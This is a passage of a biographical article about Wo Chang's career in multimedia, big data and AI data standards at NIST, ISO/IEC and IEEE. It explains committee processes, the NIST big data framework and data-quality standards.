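# Wo Chang: career in big data and AI data standards at NIST, ISO/IEC and IEEE

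## How standards committees work, and Chang's early career in internet and multimedia standards

Wo L. Chang is a data standards specialist who made his career at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards, where he became Digital Data Advisor of the Information Technology Laboratory. He is best known for leading international work on big data standards from 2013, and for later serving as the first convenor, or head, of the working group on data for artificial intelligence (AI) under the global standards bodies ISO and IEC. Big data means datasets whose size, variety, speed or variability needs systems that can grow with them. David Boyd has since succeeded Chang as convenor. Before his work on big data, Chang spent about two decades working on internet protocols and digital media.

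### What a standard is, and who votes on it

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. ISO's definition, which appears in NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), also requires that the document rest on consensus and that a recognised body approve it. Consensus here means that nobody with a serious stake sustains an objection, so it does not require unanimity. Following a standard is usually voluntary, and becomes compulsory only when a law or contract refers to it. A camera maker, for example, saves pictures as JPEG files because everyone else's software can open them.

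ISO and IEC are federations of countries. Each country votes through one national body, which for the United States in ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The two federations share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittees contain working groups. American experts prepare their country's positions in a parallel set of committees under INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards. In a list of staff committee seats from NIST (2013), the INCITS executive board is the US advisory group for JTC 1 as a whole, while a much smaller INCITS group, L3.1, covers a single ISO/IEC working group on audio and video.

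At IEEE, an association of engineers, individuals or companies vote on standards, rather than countries. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for web pages, asks its member organisations to approve a text after a working group has declared it stable. W3C (1998) explained this process when it put one of the specifications Chang worked on to a vote. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the protocols the web runs on, has no formal membership. Anyone can join a mailing list, and the chairs of each group judge whether the group has reached "rough consensus".

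NIST has no vote of its own in ISO. Industry leads the American standards system, and government agencies are one group of interested parties among many. NIST describes its part as doing research before a standard exists, contributing expertise while a committee writes it, and helping people adopt it afterwards. The agency also publishes voluntary guidance under its own name, which can be influential even though countries don't vote on it. Chang has worked on both international standards and NIST guidance.

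An ISO text goes through these stages on its way to publication, by ISO's own account:

1. Countries that take an active part in the committee, known as P-members, vote for three months on a proposal for a new standard. A majority must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts.
2. A working group writes successive drafts until its experts agree that they have the best technical solution.
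3. The P-members of the parent committee comment and vote on a committee draft. They may need several rounds.
4. All ISO member countries may vote, again for three months, on a draft international standard. It passes if two-thirds of the P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes are negative.
5. A final two-month vote, yes or no, applies the same two thresholds. ISO then publishes the standard.

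The double threshold lets a minority block a draft. Suppose 40 countries vote, 30 of them P-members of the committee. If 20 P-members vote yes, the other ten vote no and all the remaining countries vote yes, the draft just passes. If one more country votes no, even one that never sent anyone to a meeting, the draft goes back to the committee.

The convenor runs stage two. The experts speak for themselves and not for their national bodies, so the convenor cannot simply count delegations. The convenor keeps the work moving, hears objections, and judges when the group agrees well enough to send its draft on, but does not decide what the text says and cannot ensure that it passes the ballots. A long list of standards from one convenor's term is therefore rather weak evidence about who had the ideas, though it is good evidence of the convenor's patience and organisation.

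### Internet protocols and SMIL

Chang was at NIST by 2 December 1992, when he wrote from a nist.gov address to ask whether a conference on network services had published its proceedings (Chang, 1992). No reliable source gives his education or the date he joined the agency.

He also began taking part in the IETF in 1992 and continued until 1997, according to a biography that NIST had on its website in 2008. Its wording needs some care. NIST put his participation under one IETF group, Audio/Video Transport, and attached six protocols to it. RTP, which numbers and timestamps packets of sound and video so that a receiver can replay them in order, did come from that group. The other five came from elsewhere in the IETF:

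- RTSP, a kind of remote control for streamed media
- SIP, which sets up calls
- RSVP, which reserves network capacity
- DHCP, which hands out network addresses
- SNMP, which monitors equipment

NIST's later biography of Chang, on its *NBD-PWG Co-Chairs* page (last updated in December 2022), omits the group's name and the references to DHCP and SNMP. Neither version lists Chang as an author of any of these protocols. Anyone can join the IETF's work, so "participated" could mean anything from steady technical work to following a mailing list.

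Chang's role in the next project is much clearer. SMIL, the Synchronized Multimedia Integration Language, is a W3C language for specifying when and where the pieces of a multimedia presentation should appear. An author lists sound clips, videos, pictures and text inside tags that play their contents either in sequence or in parallel. When W3C adopted version 1.0 in June 1998, Chang was leading NIST's project on streaming synchronised multimedia. In his endorsement, included in W3C's *TESTIMONIALS*, he singled out how SMIL let applications connect to RTP and RTSP. SMIL worked one layer above these IETF protocols, which carried the streams that SMIL arranged for a viewer.

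According to the 2008 biography, Chang was an original member of the SMIL working group and stayed for more than five years. W3C (2001) listed 47 members for version 2.0, most of them from companies such as Microsoft, Nokia and RealNetworks. Chang was a member but not an editor. NIST claimed on a project sheet to have "co-authored" SMIL 1.0. That is reasonable if it means that NIST belonged to the group that prepared the text, but it does not show which parts, if any, Chang drafted.

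Chang certainly wrote software. Programmers can read the same written specification differently. For example, a SMIL page might be meant to start a narration and a video together, but on a slow connection the video arrives two seconds late. If the specification allows the narration either to wait or to start without the video, two companies will build players that treat the same page differently, and they may not notice until the page's author complains. Reference software is a working program built from the specification. Building it exposes such gaps, and other developers can compare their own products with it.

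Chang's program was S2M2, a SMIL player written in Java that ran inside a web browser. Chang and Yu (1998), in *S2M2 A Java Applet-Based SMIL Player*, presented the prototype at a conference in December 1998. The following month Chang (1999), in *S2M2*, announced its release with source code that anyone could modify and redistribute. He described the player as strictly an experiment to validate and test the specification. It covered a little over 60% of SMIL's features, so it could not validate the whole specification, and it passed a little over 70% of the test cases, small sample pages that each exercise some part of the language. Chang also reported that S2M2 did not run in Netscape, then one of the two main browsers, and that users of Internet Explorer, the other, had to set its security to "Low" and reload the player before every test.

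A single working player shows that a specification can be built, but testing whether independent products handle it the same way requires bringing the companies together. NIST was well suited to do this because it was a measurement agency and didn't sell a player. It hosted the first SMIL interoperability meeting and put the vendors' test results online, according to the same project sheet.

Chang also used SMIL outside entertainment. He built ACTS, a web tool that let people in different places annotate the same multimedia material. A 1999 paper he wrote with Michelle Steves and Amy Knutilla describes a prototype for a team that had to analyse robotic welds remotely.

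### MPEG, JPEG and the problem of metadata

By 2002 Chang had moved from NIST's networking division to its Information Access Division, and his committee work had shifted mainly to MPEG, the Moving Picture Experts Group. MPEG wrote the standards behind digital television and video on CD-ROM. It was working group 11 of a JTC 1 subcommittee, at the same level as the AI data group that Chang later ran.

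In May 2002 Chang and a colleague, Mike Rubinfeld, had overall responsibility for MPEG's 60th meeting, in Fairfax, Virginia. NIST's *ITL Hosts the Moving Pictures Expert Group (MPEG) U.S. Meeting* records that more than 360 people registered. Chang also reported there as chair of a group on MPEG-7, a standard for describing the content of media files. MPEG-7 offers so many descriptions that no product was likely to support them all. His group was therefore to define "profiles", agreed subsets for particular kinds of application, which testers could check products against. By the Fairfax meeting the members had an initial agreement on how to define profiles and how to test applications on a NIST test bed.

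By 2008 Chang had also chaired MPEG's ad hoc groups on reference software for MPEG-4 and on publicising MPEG-7, and was chairing others on content-based search and on application formats. In JPEG, the sister group for still images, he was co-chairing JPSearch, a project on searching image collections. He was deputy chair of L3.1, the INCITS group that prepared the US position on MPEG.

That last post earned him an award from INCITS in February 2008, for "Excellent Standards Management". He looked after more than 700 archived documents for about 500 American companies, according to NIST's *ITL’s Wo Chang Receives INCITS Excellent Standards Management Award*. INCITS praised his leadership and his handling of specifications, working papers, reference software and test materials. NIST adds that he took an active part in the technical work, but the award was for administration. That work deserved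 credit because a standards project with hundreds of companies can't function if people are working from the wrong draft.

His own papers from these years deal mostly with metadata, which are data that describe other data, such as who made a recording, when, in what format and what it shows. Chang (2005), in *Embeding MPEG-7 Metadata Within a Media File Format*, compared two metadata schemes, ID3 for MP3 music files and EXIF for digital photographs. They differ in syntax, structure and what their terms mean, so a program that plays songs during a slideshow can't treat the two sets of descriptions as one. Chang proposed writing all such descriptions in MPEG-7 and storing them inside the MPEG-4 file format, which can hold images, sound and video.

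The market did not adopt that approach, and cameras and music players kept using EXIF and ID3. Even so, the problem closely resembles the one Chang took up later. Big data projects combine records from many sources, and the people who collected them have usually described them in incompatible ways. In both cases the data may be good but lack a shared description that lets a machine find, interpret and combine them. The resemblance is limited, because MPEG-7 dealt with media files and did not have to address most of the difficulties of big data, such as spreading storage and computation over many machines.

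### His posts at NIST before 2013

Chang's job titles followed the same path more slowly. NIST's *Our Staff*, a 2004 directory of the Information Access Division, lists him as an electronics engineer. By 2008 his permanent position was manager of the Digital Media Group, which worked on archiving and preserving digital data, the quality of moving images, and the MPEG and JPEG standards. The group's remit also came to include the long-term preservation of electronic health records. In 2008 Chang was on a year-long detail, a temporary internal assignment, as a technology analyst in NIST's Program Planning, Analysis, and Evaluation Office.

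NIST's list of Chang's publications has no dated entry between August 2006 and October 2015, so committee posts are the main evidence of his work for much of this period. The best record of them is NIST's list of committee seats from February 2013. It shows Chang in MPEG and L3.1, W3C's SMIL group, a film and television engineers' group on metadata, a health records group, and the INCITS executive board, which developed the US position on all of JTC 1. The list also includes a W3C community group on big data, but its NIST members were Mary Brady and Peter Bajcsy. Four months later, NIST started a public working group on big data, with Chang as one of its leaders.

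## The NIST Big Data Public Working Group and its framework

The NIST Big Data Public Working Group (NBD-PWG) began with a conference call on 19 June 2013. The year before, the White House had announced a big data research initiative, to which six federal departments committed more than $200 million. In January 2013, participants at a NIST forum urged the agency to start a public group to plan the standards the field needed. In its invitation to the first call, NIST (2013) wrote that disagreement over basic questions, such as how big data differed from existing data systems, was holding back progress.

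Chang co-chaired the working group with Chaitan Baru and Robert Marcus, who both came from outside NIST. According to NIST's biographies, Baru was a database researcher at the San Diego Supercomputer Center who had earlier helped IBM develop a database that ran across many machines. Marcus, chief technology officer of the firm ET-Strategies, had spent years organising standards work on software and cloud computing.

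The group was to produce a definition of big data, a taxonomy (a classification of the roles and parts in a big data system), a reference architecture and a technology roadmap. A reference architecture is a vendor-neutral description of the roles and functions in a kind of system and how they connect. NIST (2013) expanded the list to seven drafts in its charter for the group that August, adding general requirements and separate work on security and privacy, and set 27 September as the target for first drafts. Five subgroups divided the work, each with a two-hour weekly call on a different weekday.

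Anyone could join for free, and members had to assume that whatever they shared would become public. But under NIST's *NBD-WG General Guidelines* (2019), agency staff lead the group, review its products and decide what to release. Chang was the only NIST employee among the three co-chairs, so he was presumably the main link between the volunteers and the agency. A notice at the front of the published volumes states that the series records outside perspectives and does not represent official NIST positions. The framework therefore has less formal authority than an ISO standard.

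In Volume 1 of the group's final report, NIST (2019) counted over 600 participants, but in a press release the same month it cited more than 800 experts. Both figures are a poor guide to how many people did the work. In Volume 1, NIST named 38 contributors, a term it reserved for members who had regularly given substantial time to the work.

Chang's post as Digital Data Advisor suited this kind of project, because his main duty was to build a big data community inside NIST and with companies, universities and other agencies. The National Academies' *Wo Chang*, a short biography from the group's early days, adds that he was NIST Data Coordinator and worked with the Scientific Data Committee and Data Policy Group on the agency's data requirements. These are coordinating duties, and neither biography mentions a research programme of his own.

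### The volumes and their editors

The group's main product was the *NIST Big Data Interoperability Framework*. Interoperability is the ability of different tools to work together and exchange data. The first final version, which NIST (2015) dated September 2015, had seven volumes. The second, from NIST (2018), came in June 2018 and added Volumes 8 and 9. NIST published the third in October 2019. The volumes are:

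1. Definitions, which fixes the meaning of big data, data science and related terms.
2. Taxonomies, which describes the parts of the reference architecture in more detail.
3. Use Cases and General Requirements, which collects real projects and extracts what they need from a data system.
4. Security and Privacy, in which NIST (2019) examines what big data changes about protecting information, and begins to map security examples to the architecture.
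5. Architectures White Paper Survey, which compares designs that companies and others had already published.
6. Reference Architecture, which sets out the general model.
7. Standards Roadmap, which discusses standards relevant to that model.
8. Reference Architecture Interfaces, which gives examples of how the parts could communicate.
9. Adoption and Modernization, which covers barriers to adoption, the maturity of the technology and how organisations can update older systems.

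The group planned the three versions to first identify the parts of a big data system, then define general interfaces between them, and finally test those interfaces by building applications. It left Volume 5 out of the 2018 revision because that volume's survey was complete.

Nancy Grady, a physicist by training who worked on data mining at the contractor SAIC, co-chaired the definitions subgroup and edited all three versions of Volume 1 with Chang. Geoffrey Fox, a physicist who had moved into computing at Indiana University, co-chaired the use cases subgroup and edited all three versions of Volume 3 with Chang. Arnab Roy, a cryptographer at Fujitsu Laboratories, and Mark Underwood, who worked on information security at the financial company Synchrony, co-chaired the security and privacy subgroup. NIST lists both as authors, with Chang, on the 2019 edition of Volume 4.

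Orit Levin of Microsoft was the first lead co-chair for the reference architecture. David Boyd, who built data systems for the federal government and later succeeded Chang as ISO/IEC convenor, started in the roadmap subgroup and went on to co-chair the architecture work as well. The first edition of Volume 6 lists Chang, Levin and Boyd (2015) as authors. Russell Reinsch, an analyst at the Center for Government Interoperability, co-chaired the roadmap subgroup. Volume 9 is by Chang, Reinsch and Austin (2019). Claire Austin worked for Canada's environment department.

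Chang is a named editor or author of at least six volumes in the final version, alongside different specialists each time. NIST also made him the contact for readers' comments. Most likely, the specialists supplied much of the content on their own subjects while Chang coordinated the project. But NIST credits the text to the whole working group, so nobody can reliably separate his contribution from theirs.

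### The definition of big data

In Volume 1, the group defined big data as extensive datasets that "require a scalable architecture for efficient storage, manipulation, and analysis", chiefly because of their volume, variety, velocity or variability. A scalable system can handle a larger load when its owner adds resources. A company whose database has become too slow can buy a faster machine or better software, which engineers call vertical scaling, or spread the data over many machines that work in parallel, which they call horizontal scaling. Ideally, twice as many machines would process twice as much data in the same time. The group regarded the shift to horizontal scaling as what was really new about big data.

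Volume is the size of the dataset, and velocity is the rate at which data flow. A bank that checks card payments for fraud has to analyse them as they arrive, and a tight deadline can require several machines even when the dataset is fairly small.

Variety means that the data come from different repositories, subjects or types. Metadata matter most here, because a program that combines hospital scans with billing records needs a description of what each field means. Chang had met this problem earlier with songs and photographs. Variability means change in the data's rate of flow, format or structure. If a shop's web traffic rises tenfold before Christmas, its system should be able to add machines and release them in January.

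Other writers had proposed further Vs, such as veracity (accuracy) and value. The group left these out of the definition because they affect how people analyse data but don't require a different design for the system that handles it.

The definition gives no threshold in terabytes. Whether a problem counts as big data depends on the speed, cost and deadline its owner has to meet, so the same dataset could be big for a small charity and routine for Google. The definition has therefore stayed useful as hardware has improved, but it is less useful to a purchasing officer deciding whether to buy a big data product. Its phrase "extensive datasets" is also hard to reconcile with another passage in Volume 1, where the group wrote that big data is not necessarily about large amounts and that many of the difficulties can arise with less than a gigabyte.

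### The reference architecture, applied to the National Archives

In Volume 6, NIST divides a big data system into five roles. A role is a set of functions, so an organisation can fill several roles or share one with other organisations. Software or a sensor can also fill a role.

A use case from Volume 3 makes this more concrete. NIST (2019) collected 51 original cases there and three later ones, on subjects from Netflix to particle physics. In the second case, Vivek Navale and Quyen Nguyen of the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) described how the archive takes in, preserves and searches the government's electronic records. It held hundreds of terabytes, and a new batch could be anything from a few gigabytes to hundreds of terabytes. NIST matched each category of requirement to a part of the architecture, which gives roughly this picture:

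- The system orchestrator sets the requirements for the whole system and monitors whether it meets them. At NARA this would be the managers who decide, for instance, how accurately the system must categorise records.
- The data provider makes data available, along with metadata about their source and who may use them. These are the federal agencies, which send emails, photographs, scanned documents, databases and much else.
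- The application provider does the specific work of collecting, preparing and analysing the data and giving people access to them. NARA's software scans for viruses, removes empty files, converts old WordPerfect documents to PDF, builds an index and separates sensitive records from the rest.
- The framework provider supplies the general computing resources that this work runs on. NARA used Linux servers, disk storage, magnetic tape and commercial databases.
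- The data consumer receives the results. NARA's consumers include archivists and members of the public who search the records.

Two further roles, which the group called fabrics, run across all five. The management fabric covers tasks such as setting up machines, monitoring their performance and looking after data throughout its life. The security and privacy fabric covers protection at every stage. For example, a restriction on a record containing someone's medical history has to hold when the agency sends the record, when NARA indexes it and when a stranger searches for that person's name.

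A consumer of one system can also be a provider to another. For example, a historian who downloads records from NARA and builds a public database from them is a consumer of NARA's system and a provider to the new database.

The model is most useful when a system changes. Navale and Nguyen expected agencies to start keeping records in several different clouds, and wanted NARA to take custody without copying huge files between them. The architecture allows this by letting data flow "by reference", as a location and a means of access, as well as "by value", as a copy. The data provider can also run an outside program where the data are stored and send back only the results. The five roles stay the same even though the records no longer move, so the archive and the agencies could discuss the new arrangement in familiar terms. Their engineers would still have to choose the protocols, file formats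 and access rules.

The NARA case doesn't fit the model perfectly. The group's summary of NARA's requirements lists indexing under both data transformation, which is the application provider's job, and life cycle management, which falls to the orchestrator and the management fabric. It also lists storage hardware among the data consumer's needs, which looks like a mistake. Two teams could therefore follow the framework and still put the same task in different places, which weakens it as a common language.

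### Chang's aim and what the framework delivered

Chang wanted the architecture to let data scientists analyse their data "without worrying about the underlying computing environment", as he explained in Nextgov's *Making big data work*, an article on the draft NIST released in April 2015. For example, an analyst who had written a program on a laptop should be able to run it on a cluster of a hundred machines without rewriting it.

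A reference architecture can't achieve this alone. Two cloud companies may agree that they are framework providers, but the analyst's program won't move between them unless both accept the same commands and data formats. The group deliberately left such details out of Volume 6, which excludes detailed specifications for operational systems and information exchanges, as well as standards for integrating infrastructure products. The group also considered the application provider's activities too specific to each application to standardise, although it thought an industry could standardise the metadata that pass between those activities.

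Nextgov made much the same point in 2015, describing the framework as an agreed set of questions and challenges on the way to global standards. Chang's statement is therefore best read as a long-term goal. The seven volumes gave people a shared vocabulary and model for working towards it, but analysts still had to worry about the computers.

In Volume 8 of the later versions, Chang and von Laszewski (2019) used examples to describe interfaces between the roles. Chang said in NIST's press release that until then "there was no specification on how to create interoperable solutions", and that vendors would now know how to build them. He gave the example of weather forecasters, who divide the atmosphere into small blocks and model each one. With compatible components, they could replace one model with a better one and keep the rest of the system. But this depended on software companies choosing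 to follow the guidelines, and NIST named none that had.

Work on the problem continued after 2019 with the *Whitepaper on Reusable Hybrid and Multi-Cloud Analytics Service Framework* (2023), written by people who had worked on the NIST architecture and roadmap. By then, cloud companies had shifted from renting out machines towards selling finished services that hide the machines from the customer. The white paper builds on NIST's architecture and interfaces to specify how analytics services can work together, a problem it says earlier work had not addressed. This problem is narrower than the one in Volume 8, but it suggests that Chang's 2015 goal was still some way off.

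The architecture has worked better as a description of systems than as a way to make them compatible. *Foundations and Scoping of Data Science* (2023) calls it "general and comprehensive" and notes that Klein and colleagues adapted it in 2016 for national security applications. It also points out that the architecture covers systems and has no component for the study of data science itself. That criticism is a little unfair, since the group set out to describe systems. The NIST model also leaves many design choices open, which is a more practical limitation, and *Foundations and Scoping of Data Science* sketches a more concrete system of its own.

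*Composable Industrial Internet Applications for Tiered Architectures* (2016), a paper on connecting factory machines and sensors to the internet, used NIST's draft to infer what a forthcoming ISO/IEC big data standard might contain, because Chang was also the convenor of the working group preparing it, WG 9. The paper concluded that WG 9's scope did not include the physical side of such systems, and looked for that in the work of a neighbouring group on the Internet of Things.

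## Convening the ISO/IEC work on big data and data for AI

Chang's international role in big data began in November 2013, five months after the NIST group's first call. JTC 1, meeting in Perros-Guirec, France, set up a study group on big data and appointed him convenor. It asked the group to survey existing technology and standards, collect the terms people were using, look for gaps and report back within a year, which the group did. In November 2014, in Abu Dhabi, JTC 1 set up WG 9, a working group that could write standards, as the study group could not, and again appointed Chang convenor.

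JTC 1 gave WG 9 a fairly narrow job, which ISO/IEC JTC 1's *WG 9 Big Data* (2017) sets out. The group was to write foundational standards, including a vocabulary and a reference architecture, for others to build on. It could take on other work only where no other part of JTC 1 was able to do it. This presumably reassured the committees that already dealt with databases, security and cloud computing.

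WG 9 had met in person six times by the end of 2016, in Bremen, Ciudad Real and Brasília in 2015 and then in Dublin, Beijing and Virginia. JTC 1 dates the Beijing meeting, the group's fifth, to July 2015, but that would put its start three days after the second meeting ended in Spain. The correct date is almost certainly July 2016. WG 9 also ran workshops alongside the last three meetings, with workshop attendance ranging from about 20 in Virginia to more than 80 in Beijing.

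In 2017 JTC 1 created SC 42, a subcommittee for AI, and decided to move WG 9's projects into it. SC 42 endorsed the transfer at its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018. On 7 May JTC 1 moved the projects and disbanded WG 9 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Business Plan 2020*, 2020). SC 42 had no working group for big data until its second meeting, in Sunnyvale, California, where it created WG 2 and made Chang convenor on 12 October 2018. The 2020 plan dates that meeting to 18–20 October, apparently by mistake. A history of SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024) gives 8–12 October, which fits the date of Chang's appointment.

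In April 2020 SC 42 renamed WG 2 from "Big Data" to "Data" and widened its scope to data for AI, big data and analytics. This probably changed the group's work more than the move to SC 42 had. A few thousand X-rays for training a medical AI system might fit on a laptop and so not count as big data, but their quality matters a great deal. In October 2021 SC 42 reconfirmed Chang for another term, along with the convenors of three other working groups.

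By 2020 Chang was also one of SC 42's liaison officers to two other subcommittees, SC 32 and SC 29. Liaison officers keep committees informed of each other's work, partly so that they don't write conflicting standards. SC 32 deals with data management, and SC 29 is the parent committee of MPEG and JPEG, where Chang had spent much of his earlier career.

### The big data standards

WG 9 and WG 2 produced five big data documents, followed by a standard on managing big data analytics. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2021) names the project editors, who were responsible for the drafts, and Chang was not one of them.

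| Standard | Subject | Editor | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 20546 | Overview and vocabulary | David Boyd (US) | February 2019 |
| ISO/IEC TR 20547-1 | How to apply the reference architecture | David Boyd (US) | August 2020 |
| ISO/IEC TR 20547-2 | Use cases and requirements | Ray Walshe (Ireland) | January 2018 |
| ISO/IEC 20547-3 | Reference architecture | Ray Walshe (Ireland) | March 2020 |
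| ISO/IEC TR 20547-5 | Standards roadmap | David Boyd (US) | February 2018 |
| ISO/IEC 24668 | Process management for big data analytics | Gautam Banerjee (India) | November 2022 |

"TR" marks a technical report, which contains no requirements. The table leaves out Part 4 of the 20547 series, on security and privacy, because JTC 1's security subcommittee, SC 27, wrote it.

Parts 2 and 5 came out before SC 42 first met, so they should be credited to WG 9, although later announcements credit SC 42. SC 42 also lists Boyd and Walshe as editors of these two parts from October 2018, months after publication. The names may well be right, but the dates don't reliably show when the two men did the work.

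The English version of the vocabulary is 12 pages long. Part 3, the architecture, describes a big data system through two views, according to its scope as reproduced in *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 2*, a catalogue page from the standards seller iTeh Standards. The "user view" defines the roles in the system and their activities, and the "functional view" defines the layers of software components that carry out those activities. In the National Archives example, the user view would show who has to index the records, and the functional view would show where the indexing software sits relative to the storage and the search tool.

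In April 2019 SC 42 sent Part 3 forward for a second round as a draft international standard. It appeared more than five years after JTC 1 set up WG 9. Its main purpose is to give people a common language and a way to compare systems. Like NIST's architecture, it doesn't by itself make products work together.

ISO/IEC 24668 is about running an organisation more than designing a system. It groups the necessary processes into five categories, which a supermarket chain that wanted to predict its sales might apply as follows:

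- Stakeholder processes: managers and suppliers agree what the predictions are for.
- Competency development: the chain trains or hires people who can make and interpret them.
- Data management: staff collect, describe and store the sales records.
- Analytics development: analysts build the prediction model and check it against past sales.
- Technology integration: engineers connect the model to the system that orders stock.

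This standard began as a proposal from India. In October 2018 SC 42 passed it to WG 2 along with two Chinese proposals on big data interfaces. Interfaces were closer to Chang's aim at NIST of letting people swap one component for another. But SC 42 approved the Indian project in August 2019, and neither Chinese proposal had become a WG 2 project by September 2021.

ISO periodically reviews its standards to decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw them. In June 2026 it listed its reviews of the vocabulary and the architecture as closed but had not yet listed the outcomes.

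### What the ISO texts took from NIST

The NIST and ISO/IEC documents divide the subject in nearly the same way. NIST's volumes on definitions, use cases, security and privacy, architecture and the standards roadmap each have an ISO/IEC counterpart. This similarity is weak evidence of borrowing, since any committee on the subject might have chosen the same headings.

The wording of the big data definition in ISO/IEC 20546 almost certainly came from NIST. The standard defines big data as extensive datasets that need a scalable technology because of their volume, variety, velocity or variability. NIST's definition, published in 2015, more than three years before the standard, lists the same four characteristics and differs mainly in using the word "architecture" instead of "technology".

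NIST's ideas most likely reached the ISO/IEC series through Chang and Boyd. Chang led both efforts. Boyd worked on NIST's roadmap and architecture, and edited the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the roadmap and the guide to applying the architecture. But an Irish editor handled the use cases and the architecture itself, and other countries could demand changes to every part. Ideas could also have passed from ISO/IEC to NIST, which published new versions of its framework in 2018 and 2019, while the ISO/IEC architecture was still in draft. The ISO/IEC series is therefore not simply NIST's framework republished, and some of the passages they share may not have started at NIST.

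### Data quality for machine learning

A machine learning program finds patterns in examples, so faults in the examples tend to become faults in the program. In October 2019 SC 42 asked WG 2 to study whether an existing model of data quality, ISO/IEC 25012, could be extended to AI. The ISO/IEC 5259 series followed. SC 42 finished approving Parts 1, 3 and 4 on 31 July 2020 and Part 2 on 1 January 2021. The editors came from South Korea, Germany, China and Japan.

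Suppose a team wants to predict heart disease and has the records of 1,000 past patients. The series would help in these ways:

- Part 1 supplies the terms, examples and a model of the data's life cycle, so that the team and the hospital mean the same thing by "data quality".
- Part 2 supplies measures of quality and guidance on reporting the results.
- Part 3 sets requirements for managing quality over time. It leaves the detailed methods and metrics to the organisation, which might decide, for example, how many missing values it will tolerate.
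- Part 4 describes the working process, including how to label data. A label is the answer the program should learn, in this case whether the patient developed heart disease.
- Part 5 is for the hospital's board. In *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2025), ISO and IEC describe it as a framework for directing and overseeing the work covered by the other parts.
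- Part 6 is to cover ways of displaying data quality, such as a chart that shows where the gaps are.

Part 2 builds on ISO/IEC 25012 and two other sets of data quality standards, according to AI Standards Hub's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)*. One characteristic in ISO/IEC 25012 is completeness, which in its simplest form is the number of values present divided by the number that should be present.

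Each patient's record should contain four values: age, blood pressure, whether the patient smokes, and whether they later developed heart disease. That makes 4,000 values in all. If 120 blood pressures, 240 smoking entries and 40 outcomes are missing, 3,600 values remain:

completeness = 3,600 / 4,000 = 90%

How complete the dataset is depends on what the team counts. If no patient is missing more than one value, 400 of the 1,000 records have a gap, so only 60% of the records are complete. The gaps also differ in importance. The team may be able to estimate a missing blood pressure, but a program that learns from labelled examples can't use the 40 patients whose outcome is unknown.

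An average can also hide where the gaps are. If 800 of the patients came from a large hospital and 200 from a small one, and all 120 missing blood pressures are from the small one, completeness for blood pressure is 88% overall but only 40% at the small hospital. The program may work badly there.

Completeness also does not measure accuracy. A clerk could fill every blood pressure gap with 120/80, a common healthy reading, which would raise the score to 100% and make the data worse. This is a good reason to have the other parts of the series, because a measure is only useful if someone asks how the organisation achieved the result.

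None of these parts came out while Chang was convenor. ISO and IEC published Parts 1, 3 and 4 in July 2024. Part 2 was still unfinished in October, when SC 42 reappointed its editor, but came out later that year. Part 5 followed in February 2025, and Part 6 was at ballot in December 2025.

Chang contributed at the start of the series, as convenor when SC 42 approved the first four parts and experts began drafting them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, dates the first published draft of Part 1 to June 2023, after he had left the post, so others took the text through its last major votes. DIN dates the start of work on Part 5 to February 2022, and it is unclear whether Chang was still convenor then.

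### Chang's public statements

Chang has said little in public under his own name about data for AI. His fullest statement from these years is a short quotation about the 20547 series in ANSI's *Big Data Update* (2020), which ANSI adapted from ISO's website. He said the series covered what architects, application providers and decision makers should consider before deploying a big data system, and that it would increase trust across the industry, "ensuring big data technologies are interoperable and used safely and effectively".

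"Ensuring" is too strong. The series provides a shared model and a list of things to consider, but an organisation could follow it closely and still use its data carelessly or buy products that don't work together. As at NIST, Chang was describing what he hoped people would do with the document. He was also announcing a new publication, and convenors rarely discuss the limits of their work in such announcements.

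In 2022 he spoke on "Data Quality for Analytics and Machine Learning" at an SC 42 workshop, in a session on new approaches to AI standards. The programme (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2022) gives only his name and the talk's title, which nearly matches that of the 5259 series. Neither the title nor the 2020 quotation shows what he thought about AI more broadly.

### Boyd's succession and the limits of the post

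Chang left as convenor between October 2021, when SC 42 reconfirmed him, and April 2023. At its April 2023 meeting in Berlin, SC 42 thanked WG 2's "past and interim convenors", so somebody had filled in after he left. SC 42's highlights of its two meetings in 2022 mention a new convenor for WG 5 but no change at WG 2, so he may have left late in the period, though the highlights are selective. It is not clear why he left or who the interim convenor was.

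Chang probably left before his term ended. In October 2024 SC 42 appointed the convenors of WG 1, WG 3 and WG 4 for three years, from 2025 to 2027. If the terms it renewed in 2021 were the same length, his would have run until the end of 2024.

Boyd was convenor by September 2024, according to the *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024), and may have taken over as early as the Berlin meeting. That November, ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed him as convenor and Chang as a previous officer. Boyd was an obvious candidate because he had edited three of the group's documents and worked with Chang at NIST. By 2024 the group's possible future topics included testing training data for bias, tracing where datasets came from, and building datasets to train large language models.

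Boyd is also American, but an American convenor doesn't give the United States control of the group's programme. At SC 42's October 2024 meeting in Versailles, WG 2 recommended ballots on two new projects, a framework for describing machine learning models and guidance on removing identifying details from training data. The United States objected to both. The United Kingdom also objected to the first, and seven countries abstained on it. No other country objected to the second. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) shows that SC 42 agreed to launch both ballots anyway, but it gives no reasons for the objections.

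The objections did not stop the projects, because the resolutions only started a ballot in which each country could still vote no. Boyd's group had forwarded two proposals that his own country opposed. A convenor who blocked proposals to suit his national body would be misusing the post, and Chang had worked under the same constraint.

WG 2 doesn't fully control its workload either. At the same meeting, WG 4 recommended a ballot on guidance about the quality of data that generative AI produces. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected, but SC 42 agreed to launch that ballot too. If the project passed, it would go to WG 2.

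## IEEE work on metadata, and Chang's position since 2022

From 2017 Chang also led work at IEEE on how a computer can combine datasets that different organisations have described in different ways, a problem that the NIST and ISO/IEC architectures had left largely open. He chaired the Big Data Governance and Metadata Management (BDGMM) group, where "governance" means deciding who may use data, who is responsible for them and when to delete them.

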